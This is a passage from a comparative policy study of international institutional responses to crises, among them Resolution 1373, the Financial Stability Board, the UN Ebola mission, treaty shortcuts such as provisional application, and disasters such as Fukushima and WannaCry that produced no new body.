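The resolution required every state to criminalize the funding of terrorist acts, freeze the assets of the people behind them, deny them shelter and bring them to trial. These requirements were binding because the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to peace. Other parts were requests, for instance to exchange information faster and join the existing treaties on terrorism.

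The same text set up a committee of all the Council's members, hosted by the UN, to monitor what states did. The committee had 30 days to draw up a work programme, and the Council called on every state to report to the committee within 90 days, by 27 December. The committee could not punish governments itself, as sanctions would have needed another decision by the Council.

Very little about the committee was new. The Council created it under its ordinary rules of procedure and already had a similar one overseeing its 1999 sanctions against the Taliban. At first the committee had no staff. Under the resolution, it was to have "appropriate expertise" and work out with the Secretary-General what support it needed.

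The substance was partly old too. Governments had already drawn up twelve treaties and protocols against terrorism, but few states had joined them, according to the United Nations (2001). The most relevant, a 1999 convention on the financing of terrorism, was not yet in force. The change was that similar duties now bound every state, whether or not it had joined a treaty, and every government was expected to account for itself to the same committee.

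This was also what critics disliked. The Council had usually dealt with particular threats, such as a war or a government that harboured terrorists, but in Resolution 1373 it laid down general rules with no end date, including rules from a convention that states had been free not to join. Fifteen governments, five of them with a veto, had in effect legislated for the other 174 UN members. According to Hinojosa Martínez, the Council's lawmaking caused much controversy among scholars and governments, including over whether it had exceeded its powers.

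Rosand (2004), in *The Security Council As "Global Legislator"*, replies that the Charter has evolved to let the Council legislate in certain circumstances. Terrorist groups are not states, and the Council needs a way to deal with them through a system made up of states. Rosand wants the Council to observe safeguards whenever it legislates, so that most governments regard the rules as appropriate and co-operate. Hinojosa Martínez examines the Charter, its history and governments' reactions, and also concludes that the Council has the capacity to legislate.

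Rosand's reply is fairly convincing for Resolution 1373. The vote was unanimous, and more states joined the terrorism treaties afterwards. The reply would be weaker for a rule many states disliked, because it relies on broad co-operation, which the Security Council could not count on in that case.

### The Financial Stability Board

Lehman Brothers, a large American investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Six and a half months later, on 2 April 2009, G20 leaders in London agreed to expand the Financial Stability Forum, according to the G20's *Declaration on Strengthening the Financial System* (2009). The Forum became the Financial Stability Board (2009), which published a notice of its new structure the same day.

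The finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7, a group of rich countries, had set up the Forum in 1999. It brought together central banks, treasuries and regulators from the main financial centres, along with bodies such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The Board kept the Forum's basic job of spotting weaknesses in the financial system and getting the authorities to act on them. Mario Draghi of the Bank of Italy stayed on as chair, and the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, which serves central banks, remained the host.

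The Forum had decided in March 2009 to admit the rest of the G20, Spain and the European Commission. This brought in China, India and Brazil, among others. The London changes went further:

- The Board got a full-time secretary-general, a larger secretariat and a steering committee to run it between its two full meetings a year.
- It was to plan for crises at large banks that operate in several countries, and to help set up "supervisory colleges", groups of regulators from different countries who jointly oversee one such bank.
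- It was to review the work of the bodies that write international financial standards, and to run early-warning exercises with the IMF.
- Members undertook to apply international standards, including twelve key ones, and to let other members review how well they did so.

The Board could not compel anyone. The standard-setting bodies now had to report to it but kept their independence. A country that ignored the standards risked a critical review, but the notice mentions no penalty.

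The Board was therefore mostly an old body that the G20 had enlarged and renamed. The peer reviews were probably the most important addition, because they gave members a regular way to check each other. The G20 could add all this without a treaty or a new headquarters.

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House comparison of crises, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) criticise the wider reforms that the Board was part of. The banking crisis hurt developing countries, but they had little say in the rules that followed because rich countries dominated the institutions that wrote them. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that this helped entrench inequalities that persist today.

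The Board promised in its founding notice to do more regional outreach and to review periodically which countries could join. Its chair could invite non-members to full meetings, and its working groups could include them. These measures and the addition of new members partly addressed the complaint from large emerging economies. They did much less for small, poor countries, which might be invited but had no seat where the Board made its decisions.

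### The UN Ebola mission

The Ebola epidemic in West Africa had no single starting day. It began in December 2013, but WHO declared an international emergency only on 8 August 2014. Known cases rose from 528 in mid-June to 5,335 in mid-September. American epidemiologists projected that Liberia and Sierra Leone alone could have 1.4 million cases by mid-January, including unreported ones. WHO's estimate of the money it needed rose from $71 million to $600 million within about a month, according to *The Mission to Stop Ebola* (Lupel and Snyder 2017), a study for the International Peace Institute, a think tank.

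On 29 August the presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone asked the UN to co-ordinate international help with the Ebola epidemic. The Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, proposed a special mission on 17 September. The Security Council declared the epidemic a threat to international peace the next day, and on 19 September the General Assembly approved the UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response, according to the United Nations (2016). This was six weeks after the emergency declaration.

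The mission took over co-ordinating the UN's response from WHO, which kept the lead on medical questions. Its job was to get the UN agencies working to one plan and supply them with transport and equipment. At a conference in Accra, Ghana, from 15 to 18 October, the agencies agreed who would do what. Charities had treated patients for months before the mission arrived, and some expected it to co-ordinate them as well, but it was set up to co-ordinate the UN.

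The mission was formally new, and the first emergency health mission in the UN's history, but Ban's officials assembled it largely from the UN's peacekeeping operations. Many of the planners came from the peacekeeping departments, and the first head, Anthony Banbury, had been a senior official in the department that supplies field missions. The UN Mission in Liberia lent staff, vehicles and aircraft. The new mission could buy more immediately because it had money from UN members' compulsory contributions and did not have to wait for donors.

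The UN Secretariat had no list of epidemiologists to call on, however, so the mission had to borrow specialists from other agencies. It had 84 international staff in the region by 14 October and 211 by the end of December. It had no member states of its own, and Ban meant it to be temporary from the start, so it fits the definition of an international body only loosely. It closed on 31 July 2015, after ten months, and WHO took over.

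By 1 December, patients in treatment and isolation made up more than 70% of cases in Guinea, Liberia and most of Sierra Leone, up from 28% a month earlier. The mission met its 70% target but missed the next one, 100% by 1 January. It is uncertain how much of the improvement the mission caused, because local health workers, charities and foreign governments were also expanding their work.

The mission's founding was widely seen as a rebuke to WHO, according to the Associated Press (2015). *After Ebola outbreak missteps, WHO must re-establish itself* (United Nations, 2015) summarises the July 2015 findings of an independent expert panel that WHO's members had asked to assess the response. The panel criticised WHO but still wanted it to lead in future health emergencies. It accepted that the mission had brought in political and financial support, but found it less successful at co-ordinating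 work in the affected countries. It advised against setting up another full UN mission for such a crisis.

Lupel and Snyder describe several problems with the mission. Its headquarters in Accra was far from the outbreak, and some people treating patients hardly ever met mission staff. Aid workers had to learn new procedures during the epidemic, although they already knew those of the UN's humanitarian office. The planners also consulted few charities and hardly anyone in the affected communities.

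The UN defended the mission by arguing that the existing arrangements had already failed. Its own review, based on 175 interviews, concluded that the idea of the mission had been "validated", though many interviewees wanted a lighter version. Lupel and Snyder agree that the alternatives would not have provided the medical expertise or direction needed. They also credit the mission with helping to attract money. Donors had provided $155 million by September 2014, and by January 2015 the total was $5.1 billion, about half of it already paid out.

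The two assessments are not independent, because the International Peace Institute had carried out the UN's review with Ban's office. Alarm about the disease itself would also have led some donors to give money. Still, even the critical panel thought that by September 2014 the UN had to do something highly visible.

Ban later nearly conceded the main point. In the United Nations' *Strengthening the global health architecture* (2016), he backed WHO as the single leader in health crises and said the UN would appoint any future co-ordinator through its existing structures.

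### How long each case took

The table gives the time from each shock to the decision to act, to the formal founding and to the first real work. For the two epidemics, the count starts when WHO declared an international emergency. Counting from the first cases would add about eight months for Ebola and one or two for COVID-19. The financial crisis is harder to date because trouble in the American mortgage market began more than a year before Lehman failed.

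The entries in the last column are hard to compare. The International Energy Agency and the nuclear treaties were meant for future emergencies, so the date of their first use depended mainly on when an emergency occurred. The date given for the treaties is the earliest on which the duty to warn could apply. The Financial Stability Board had no waiting period because it took over work that the Forum was already doing.

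| Body or treaties | Start of the count | Decision to act | Formal founding | First real work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-Terrorism Committee | Attacks, 11 September 2001 | 17 days | 17 days | 15 weeks (deadline for states' first reports) |
| UN Ebola mission | WHO emergency, 8 August 2014 | 6 weeks | 6 weeks | 10 weeks (joint plan agreed in Accra) |
| ACT-Accelerator | WHO emergency, 30 January 2020 | 8 weeks | 12 weeks | Almost 13 months (first international vaccine shipment, to Ghana) |
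| Nuclear accident treaties | Chernobyl explosion, 26 April 1986 | 25 days | 5 months | 6 months at the earliest (duty to warn in force) |
| Financial Stability Board | Lehman bankruptcy, 15 September 2008 | 6 months | 6½ months | 6½ months (Forum's work continued) |
| International Energy Agency | Oil embargo, October 1973 | 4 months | 13 months | 17 years (first joint emergency plan, January 1991) |

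## Which legal shortcuts let a new body start before ratification is complete?

The International Energy Agency's board first met on the day sixteen governments signed its treaty, fourteen months before the treaty entered into force. The members could start because they had agreed to apply the treaty provisionally. Provisional application is the most common legal shortcut, but there are several others, and founders have sometimes combined them.

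### Provisional application

Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows states to apply a treaty, or part of one, before it enters into force if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. The article does not specify what obligations states have to each other in the meantime.

The International Law Commission's *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties, with commentaries thereto* (2021) answers most of these questions. UN members elect the Commission's legal experts to clarify international law. The Guide's twelve guidelines are not binding, but the UN General Assembly (2021) took note of them and asked for them to be circulated as widely as possible.

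Provisional application can start on signature, on a fixed date, when a state sends a notice or when an international organisation adopts a decision. If the treaty does not provide for it, states can agree to it separately. Caribbean governments did this for their Climate Change Centre, whose founding agreement needed seven ratifications. In February 2002 they signed a short protocol to apply the agreement among themselves immediately. A single state can also offer to apply a treaty provisionally, but the others must expressly accept the offer.

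A state that applies a treaty provisionally is legally bound by it unless the states have agreed otherwise. If it breaks the treaty, it is responsible to the other states and cannot use its own laws as an excuse. It can later argue that its officials had no power to agree to provisional application only if agreeing obviously violated a fundamental rule of its own law.

Provisional application differs most from full membership in how it ends. It stops when the treaty enters into force for the state, or when the state tells the others that it does not intend to join. The International Law Commission decided against a general notice period, partly to keep the arrangement flexible, but said that states should give enough warning before they stop applying a treaty that sets up an institution. Otherwise, a new body with staff to pay could lose a large contributor almost immediately.

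### The energy agreement, from signature to entry into force

The energy agreement committed all sixteen signatories to apply it from 18 November 1974 "to the extent possible not inconsistent with their legislation". A government with no legal power to ration petrol, for example, could have declined to do so without breaking the agreement. This exception ended for each member once the agreement was fully in force for it. According to the IEA's official history, no member ever needed the exception, and all of them paid their contributions. But no oil emergency triggered the sharing scheme in those months, so members did not have to keep their most expensive promise, which was to share oil.

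The founders expected ratification to take six months or more and set a deadline of 1 May 1975. Only Luxembourg and Japan met it, both in the last week of April. The agency's board then repeatedly extended the deadline, usually by three to six months, and asked the late governments to explain the delay.

The agreement needed the consent of at least six states holding 60% of the votes to enter into force. Ten states had consented by 18 December 1975, but together they held too few votes. The United States followed on 9 January 1976, and the agreement took effect ten days later. Italy did not complete the process until February 1978, and Turkey until April 1981, more than six years after signing. Both had applied the agreement provisionally until then.

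A government applying the agreement provisionally could leave on 60 days' notice. Afterwards it had to give twelve months' notice, which no member could do before November 1977. The agency was therefore easiest to leave in its first months, when it was also least established, but no founder left.

### Syria's two weeks

In August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and Russia proposed that Syria instead give up its chemical weapons by joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague implements.

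The OPCW's *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan* (2013) says that Syria notified the UN Secretary-General on 12 September 2013 that it intended to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally, and deposited its accession two days later. On 19 September it sent the OPCW a list of its chemical weapons and where it kept them. On 27 September the OPCW's Executive Council approved a plan to eliminate them by mid-2014, with inspections from 1 October, according to the OPCW-UN Joint Mission's *OPCW Executive Council adopts historic decision on destruction of Syria chemical weapons* (2013). The convention did not enter into force for Syria until 14 October.

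Syria's accession would have taken effect after thirty days anyway, so provisional application brought the start of inspections forward by only about two weeks. It saved more time on the list of Syria's weapons, which a new member normally has to submit within thirty days after the convention enters into force for it. The other reasons for the speed were the threat of air strikes, a deal between Washington and Moscow, and an organisation that already had inspectors.

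The legal basis was somewhat weak. The convention has no clause on provisional application, and its negotiators never discussed one. The International Law Commission cites Syria as an example of a state that offered provisional application by declaration, and notes that no party objected. By the Commission's own standard, however, the absence of objections is not enough. The Executive Council endorsed Syria's request, but only 41 of the convention's 189 parties sat on the council. No party had a reason to challenge the legal basis, because they all wanted the weapons gone.

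### Forty-seven years of provisional trade rules

Twenty-three governments agreed on large tariff cuts in Geneva in 1947 and recorded them in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). They intended it as a temporary arrangement until a new International Trade Organization could take charge. Eight of them, including the United States, Britain and France, began to apply the GATT provisionally on 1 January 1948. The US Congress never approved the organisation's charter, and the Truman administration gave up seeking approval in December 1950. The GATT remained provisional until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

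Legally, the agreement had no secretariat of its own, and its staff belonged to the interim commission set up to prepare for the organisation that was never created.

Governments applied most of the trade rules only as far as their existing legislation allowed, so old laws that conflicted with the agreement could survive for decades. The United States, for instance, kept imposing duties on subsidised imports without the proof of harm to an American industry that the agreement required.

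Any government could stop applying the GATT on 60 days' notice, but few did, because members would have lost their lower tariffs by leaving. A legally temporary arrangement can evidently last if each member gains from it every year. It is harder to know whether a body whose benefits appear only in an emergency would last too.

### Constitutions and parliaments

Some governments cannot use provisional application. Colombia and Costa Rica joined the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties with reservations to Article 25, which covers provisional application, because their constitutions did not permit it. The free trade agreements of the European Free Trade Association, which includes Norway and Switzerland, often let a state apply them provisionally only if its constitutional requirements permit it.

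Parliaments complain instead that they may have to vote on a treaty that is already being applied, although the International Law Commission says provisional application is not "a means of bypassing domestic procedures". Britain and the European Union signed their trade agreement on 30 December 2020 and began applying it two days later. The European Parliament consented at the end of April 2021, when a refusal would have disrupted trade that had been running under the new rules for almost four months.

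A parliament's vote against a treaty does not necessarily stop it. In July 2020 the parliament of Cyprus rejected the European Union's trade agreement with Canada, which had applied provisionally since 2017. The Cypriot government did not formally notify its partners that ratification had failed, and the agreement continued to apply provisionally.

A different problem can arise when a parliament never votes. In 1994 the United States agreed to apply new rules on seabed mining provisionally, and so became a provisional member of the International Seabed Authority. The Senate did not approve the Law of the Sea convention, and American provisional membership lapsed in November 1998. Such a time limit protects parliaments, but it can leave a new body without its most important member. The energy agency's board avoided this by extending its deadlines.

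### The Yukos dispute

The energy agreement and the GATT both limited provisional application to what national law allowed. Neither clause caused a serious crisis, but a similar one in the Energy Charter Treaty led to one of the largest arbitration awards in history.

Governments signed the Energy Charter Treaty in December 1994 to protect foreign investment in energy. It lets investors take a government to arbitration. Signatories agreed to apply it provisionally as far as this was consistent with their constitutions, laws and regulations, unless they declared on signing that they could not. Russia signed without such a declaration and never ratified the treaty.

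From 2003 the Russian authorities issued enormous tax bills to Yukos, then the country's largest oil company. They auctioned off its main production unit, and the company went bankrupt in 2006. Its majority shareholders claimed that Russia had expropriated them, and in July 2014 a tribunal in The Hague awarded them about $50 billion.

Much of the dispute was about what the clause on national law meant. Russia argued that each provision of the treaty had to be compared with national law separately. Russian law did not allow arbitrators to decide disputes about taxes and other acts of public authority, so in Russia's view the arbitration clause had never applied. The tribunal held that the treaty applied either in full or not at all, and that all of it applied because Russian law allowed provisional application of treaties in general.

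Dutch judges also disagreed with one another. The district court in The Hague accepted Russia's argument in 2016 and annulled the awards. The appeal court reinstated them in 2020. It held that a provision was exempt from provisional application only if national law prohibited applying that provision provisionally, and that Russian law did not. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld this view in 2021 and rejected Russia's last appeal in October 2025.

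Russia announced in August 2009 that it would not ratify the Energy Charter Treaty, and the treaty stopped applying provisionally to Russia 60 days later. But it protects investments made before that date for another twenty years.

The Russian government was probably surprised to be bound by a treaty its parliament had never approved. Other governments may have concluded that provisional application is risky. A narrower lesson is that the clause must specify whether national law limits the whole treaty or individual provisions, and who has to declare such a limit and when. Negotiators with a deadline of a few weeks may well copy an old clause without settling these points.

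### A low threshold and signatures that bind

The Early Notification Convention of 1986 needed the consent of only three states to take effect, and states could consent by signing. Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway did so on the day of adoption, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. The treaty entered into force a month later.

The binding signatures mattered more than the low threshold. The next states to consent were Finland and the Soviet Union in December 1986, then Ukraine and Belarus on 26 January 1987. If the drafters had required ratification, the treaty would not have reached its threshold of three until that day in January and would have entered into force on 26 February, four months later than it did.

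At first, however, the convention bound just three states, and only Czechoslovakia among them had nuclear power plants. The Soviet Union was bound from 24 January 1987. A year after its adoption, the convention was in force for thirteen states. The United States was not bound until October 1988, France until April 1989 and Britain until March 1990.

The convention also allowed provisional application, and two states used it. The Netherlands did so when it signed, and ratified five years later. North Korea declared that it would apply the convention provisionally because nuclear safety was urgent, and it has still not ratified.

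A government can bind itself by signature alone only if its law does not require parliament to approve the treaty first, or if parliament has already approved it. Costa Rica's reservations to the Vienna Convention also covered binding signature, because its constitution requires the legislature to approve every treaty. Most governments that signed the nuclear convention in September 1986 did so subject to ratification.

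### Using consent that states have already given

The OECD Council created the energy agency by a decision that took effect the same day. No parliament had to approve it, because the OECD's treaty, which governments had ratified years before, gave the Council the power to make binding decisions.

The founders could have put the whole energy programme into that decision, but they added a treaty because they wanted parliaments to commit to the programme and wanted an independent legal text. Japan's case showed that the decision would have been enough. Japan never ratified the treaty because, as it gave notice, it was already bound by the decisions of the Council and the agency's board.

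A binding resolution of the UN Security Council works the same way on a larger scale. Every UN member has agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, so Resolution 1373 on terrorism bound them all on the night of the vote. The UN Security Council (2013) also endorsed the plan for Syria on the day the OPCW approved it and required Syria to comply, so Syria was bound whatever the status of its provisional application.

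A UN Security Council resolution is hard to reverse. A single state cannot withdraw from it, and if the resolution has no end date, any of the five permanent members can veto a proposal to end it. This is the strongest of the shortcuts, but it is available only if no permanent member vetoes the original resolution.

### Doing without legal force

A summit declaration created the Financial Stability Board in April 2009. Its charter creates no legal rights or obligations, so there was nothing to ratify. The Board worked for almost four years before it became an association under Swiss law, with its own legal personality, in January 2013. Until then it relied on the legal personality of its host, the Bank for International Settlements.

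The energy agency's founders had seen the weakness of non-binding arrangements. Before 1973 the European members of the OECD had promised each other to hold emergency oil stocks, but the promise was only a recommendation and they did not fully keep it. Bank regulators benefit immediately from sharing information, whereas giving oil to a neighbour during a shortage loses a government votes at home. The founders thought no government would do it unless it could be sure the others were bound as well.

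### The routes compared

The table measures speed from the day governments agreed on the text, so it leaves out negotiating time, which was usually longer.

| Route | Example | Time to take effect | Binding force | How a state can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional application | Energy agreement, 1974 | Same day | Binding as far as national law allows | 60 days' notice |
| Low threshold, ratification only | Early Notification Convention, had there been no binding signatures | Five months | Full, but only for the first few states | One year's notice |
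| Low threshold, signatures that bind | Early Notification Convention, 1986 | One month | Full, but only for the first few states | One year's notice |
| Decision under an existing treaty | OECD Council, 1974 | Same day | Full, except for states that abstained | One year's notice, by leaving the energy agreement |
| Security Council resolution | Resolution 1373, 2001 | Same day | Full, for every UN member | No exit for a single state |
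| Arrangement without legal force | Financial Stability Board, 2009 | Same day | None | At any time |

Legal shortcuts can make up for each other's weaknesses. The energy agency's founders combined provisional application with binding decisions of the Council and the board. If one of the sixteen parliaments had refused to ratify, its government could still have chosen to stay in the agency under the decisions alone.

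## Which disasters produced no new international body, and why?

Legal shortcuts only help governments that want to create a new body. Governments founded no new international body after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, the Bhopal gas leak in 1984, the Fukushima meltdowns in 2011 or the WannaCry cyberattack in 2017. The harm may have stayed inside one country, or the blame may have fallen on one company. Governments may have thought an existing organisation was good enough, or powerful states may have objected. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same disaster, but some matter more than others.

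### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 the cooling failed in one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. Mechanical faults and operators' mistakes worsened the failure, and the core partly melted. The containment structure kept in almost all the radiation, and the accident injured nobody. About 140,000 people still left the area, according to The Option Space, a newsletter on AI geopolitics. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident and an attempt to hide it, had opened twelve days earlier.

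After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, Brazil, West Germany and Sweden asked the IAEA for a prompt review of its safety work. Sigvard Eklund, the agency's director general, went further and recommended two treaties, one on prompt warning and one on mutual help, since a country with less nuclear experience than the United States would have struggled to cope with such an accident alone. The Board of Governors rejected both because it thought clear guidelines would be enough, as Fischer recounts in *History of the IAEA*. Voluntary guidelines followed in 1984 and 1985.

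*The Option Space* argues that Three Mile Island, unlike Chernobyl, pointed to no gap in international law. But Eklund had already found that the law lacked a duty to warn, the gap Chernobyl later exposed, and governments chose not to fill it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency produced treaties on early notification and emergency assistance in 1986, after a radioactive cloud from Chernobyl had crossed borders. The comparison with 1979 is imperfect, since the 1986 drafters had existing guidelines to work from and Gorbachev wanted a treaty. Still, the best explanation for the refusal in 1979 is that the harm from Three Mile Island had stayed in one country.

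France, West Germany, Canada and Britain also stressed to the Board that nuclear safety was a matter for national authorities. The Board welcomed a larger safety programme for 1979 on condition that voluntary contributions paid for it. This reluctance can hardly have been decisive, because the same governments accepted both treaties seven years later.

Most of the lessons concerned how people ran the plant. About 700 specialists and policymakers met in Stockholm in October 1980 and found no safety reason to limit nuclear power, but recommended better training and clearer control instruments. In 1983 the IAEA created review teams of 10 to 15 experienced people, often operators from other plants, who spend two to three weeks examining how a plant works.

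### The operators' own associations

The Kemeny Commission, which investigated the Three Mile Island accident in the United States, concluded that obeying government rules was not enough and that the industry had to set and enforce its own standards. In December 1979, nine months after the accident, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It began with a small staff on loan from other organisations, and by 1986 it had more than 400 specialists.

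INPO's teams evaluated each member's plants about every 15 months. The institute also accredited training programmes, and circulated incident reports so that plants could learn from each other's mistakes. The American nuclear regulator held back its own rules on training to give the accreditation scheme a chance. Utilities had good reason to submit to this oversight, because another accident at any plant could have ruined the whole industry.

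Pate, in *Le rôle de l'INPO aux Etats-Unis*, reports that significant incidents fell from 1.64 per reactor in 1981 to 0.53 in 1985. Pate ran INPO, and the drop cannot be attributed to INPO alone because the regulator had also tightened its requirements after the accident.

Thirteen other countries with large nuclear programmes took part in INPO, but the Soviet industry seems to have learned little from Three Mile Island. After Chernobyl, the world's operators copied the American model. Nearly all of the 150 organisations running nuclear plants in 31 countries sent representatives to Moscow on 15 May 1989 to found the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). At the meeting, Lord Marshall, who ran Britain's electricity generating board, regretted that it had taken accidents to convince the operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms*.

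WANO sent its first team of foreign experts to a plant at Paks, in Hungary, in 1992. WANO says it now has more than 125 members, which run more than 460 reactors. Its members are operators, so it is not an international body in the sense of an arrangement between states. It was also slow, as the operators took three years to found it and another three to carry out a review. But operators now let foreign colleagues examine their plants, which many governments still refused to make compulsory in 2011.

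### Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate, a very poisonous chemical, at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, central India. The reaction sent about 40 tonnes of gas into the crowded neighbourhoods nearby. The state government eventually confirmed 3,787 deaths, and campaigners put the number several times higher. More than half a million people breathed the gas.

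Union Carbide, an American chemical firm, held just over half the shares in the Indian company that owned the factory. Union Carbide said that a worker had deliberately let the water in. Its critics blamed bad maintenance and pointed out that several safety systems, including the tank's refrigeration, were out of use that night.

The gas from the Bhopal plant did not leave India, but the plant's parent company was American, so the main dispute was over which country's courts should hear the case. The Indian government took over the victims' claims in 1985 and sued in New York. In 1986 an American judge sent the case back to India. In 1989 India's Supreme Court approved a settlement of $470 million, although the government had claimed more than $3 billion.

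The chemical industry responded to the Bhopal leak with a voluntary code called Responsible Care, which began in Canada in 1985 and reached the United States in 1988. The International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work, adopted a convention on preventing major industrial accidents in 1993, more than eight years after the leak. It requires employers to identify dangerous installations and prepare for accidents, and governments to plan how to protect people living nearby. Only about twenty states have ratified it.

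The number of deaths evidently did not decide how fast governments acted. In November 1986 a fire at a Sandoz warehouse near Basel washed chemicals into the Rhine and killed fish far downstream, but no people. The countries along the river agreed on a clean-up programme within a year. They shared the damage and already had a joint commission for the river. After the Bhopal gas leak, India had no neighbour with the same problem, and no agency did for chemicals what the IAEA did for nuclear power.

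Blaming one company probably mattered more here than in the other cases. It gave the Indian government a defendant with money and let other governments treat the disaster as a question of compensation.

Richer countries' interests also mattered, though less visibly. A UN commission had been negotiating a code of conduct for multinational companies since the 1970s, and this was the closest thing to a ready text on how such firms should behave abroad. Industrial and developing countries never agreed on it and gave up in 1992.

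### Fukushima and the action plan

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast, and three of its reactors melted down. The accident forced more than 160,000 people from their homes and contaminated water, food and air, according to The Japan Times (2015). Traces of radioactivity drifted around the northern hemisphere, but the dangerous contamination stayed in and near Japan. The political effects reached Europe, where Germany decided to close all its reactors by 2022 and Italian voters rejected a return to nuclear power.

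Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's director general, presented a plan to ministers in Vienna that June. Countries would test all their plants against earthquakes, tsunamis and floods within 12 to 18 months. The IAEA would then run its own checks, for example by reviewing one randomly chosen plant in ten over about three years. Since no operator could have known whose turn was next, a small team could have kept the whole industry alert. Governments would consent to the visits in advance, so they would not have to amend a treaty. Every member state would receive the reports. According to the IAEA (2011), Amano's proposals had broad support at the conference.

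The support did not last the summer. Ahram Online's *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* describes how, by the third draft, the agency was emphasising that the measures were voluntary. On 13 September the Board approved by consensus the final eight-page plan, which let the agency check a plant only if the country concerned asked. According to Energy Daily, diplomats said that pressure, mainly from the United States, had removed the compulsory reviews and the target of one plant in ten. Switzerland called the plan "a considerable step backwards" from what many states had wanted in June.

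Germany, France, Canada, Denmark and Singapore were also disappointed with the plan, according to Eco-Business' *IAEA states back post-Fukushima nuclear safety plan*. Germany, France and Canada had insisted on national responsibility after Three Mile Island, so opinion had shifted a good deal in 32 years, though not enough within the US government.

The action plan took six months, only a month longer than the Chernobyl treaties. It was weaker because Amano had attempted something harder, sending foreign experts to look for faults in plants that were working normally.

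### Switzerland's amendment

The Swiss tried again through the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a 1994 treaty that grew out of the debate after Chernobyl. In December 2013 they proposed a new paragraph for Article 18, on the design and construction of plants. The parties eventually adopted a declaration instead. The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) contains both texts.

| | Swiss amendment, 2013 | Vienna Declaration, 2015 |
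|---|---|---|
| New plants | Prevent accidents and, if one happens, avoid releases that contaminate the surroundings for a long time | Prevent accidents and, if one happens, limit such releases and avoid early or very large ones |
| Existing plants | Apply the same objectives, to identify and carry out appropriate improvements | Assess safety regularly and make improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable" |
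| Legal force | Binding on states that ratify | None, but states report on it at the convention's review meetings |

The rule on existing plants caused most of the opposition. More than half of the world's 438 reactors were at least 30 years old, and many governments feared the cost of upgrading them. Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* cites industry estimates that French utilities were spending about four times as much on safety upgrades as American ones. The amendment would have added little to the laws of France, Switzerland and most of the European Union.

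In spring 2014, two-thirds of the parties voting agreed to hold a conference on the proposed amendment within a year. A working group under Rafael Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador in Vienna, met several times to prepare for it. The United States and Russia worked against the amendment, although the crisis in Ukraine had brought their relations to their lowest point since the Cold War. Swissinfo pointed out that the United States was the largest producer of nuclear power and Russia the largest exporter of reactors.

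Opponents argued that the amendment would get stuck in national parliaments, and some found it unclear what owners of old plants would have to do. The first argument was partly self-fulfilling, since the governments making it did not want their parliaments to ratify the text. But it was also true, and it left the Swiss with only poor options.

The countries in favour of the amendment could have forced a vote and might have won it. Hans Wanner, who headed the Swiss nuclear regulator, ENSI, explained afterwards that they did not because the United States, China and India could have refused to ratify, which would have left a large number of reactors exempt. The countries in favour mostly had no nuclear plants or already met the requirements. So on 9 February 2015 the conference adopted the Vienna Declaration by consensus in a single day.

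It is unclear how far this was a defeat. Bloomberg quoted Wanner as saying that the goal of improving safety worldwide "wasn't achieved". In ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, however, Wanner calls the result a success, and the goal is described as one Switzerland would not have reached without the major nuclear countries. In *Remarks by Ambassador-at-Large Grigory Berdennikov* (2015), the Russian delegate counted the convention's survival intact as a main result.

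The declaration probably does more good than an amendment binding only Switzerland and its neighbours would have. But each government still decides which improvements to an old plant are practicable.

Opposition from powerful states explains the outcome after Fukushima better than the limited harm abroad. Chernobyl had spread radioactivity over much of Europe, yet governments still refused compulsory safety standards in 1986. The reformers after Fukushima wanted only to strengthen the IAEA and an existing treaty, so they did not fail because others thought a new organisation unnecessary. Blame on the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, also made little difference, since Amano's plan and the Swiss amendment applied to everybody's reactors.

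### WannaCry

In May 2017 a malicious program called WannaCry encrypted the files on the computers it infected and demanded payment in bitcoin. Within a day it had reached more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries. It hit more than a third of the trusts that run Britain's public hospitals, which had to cancel appointments and divert ambulances. The attack cost the health service £92 million and the world about $8 billion, according to Wilkinson and colleagues. An independent researcher stopped it on the first evening by registering a web address.

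The program used a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it. The US National Security Agency had known of the flaw and kept it secret for its own use, until hackers stole and published its tools.

The work of establishing what caused the event and who was responsible took seven months. In December the United States publicly blamed North Korea, as did Britain and several other allies. North Korea denied responsibility.

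In February 2017, three months before the WannaCry attack, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" that would require governments to report software flaws to the companies concerned. He also wanted an independent organisation to investigate attacks. He repeated the call for a convention two days after WannaCry struck, but no major government took it up. In June a UN group of government experts working on cyber security rules for states broke up without agreeing on a report.

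The changes that followed WannaCry were national. The British government centralised its response to cyberattacks and added them to the risks that its emergency unit covers. Its new National Cyber Security Centre gained authority because it had the expertise to co-ordinate the response. Wilkinson and colleagues also credit WannaCry with helping to clarify that hospitals are off limits, but the UN norms they refer to date from 2015, before the attack, so it can only have reinforced them.

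WannaCry did damage in far more countries than Chernobyl but produced no new international body, so harm across borders was not enough to create one. Wilkinson and colleagues blame the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or prepared procedures. This probably did rule out a quick treaty, but it does not explain why governments showed so little interest in negotiating one over a longer period.

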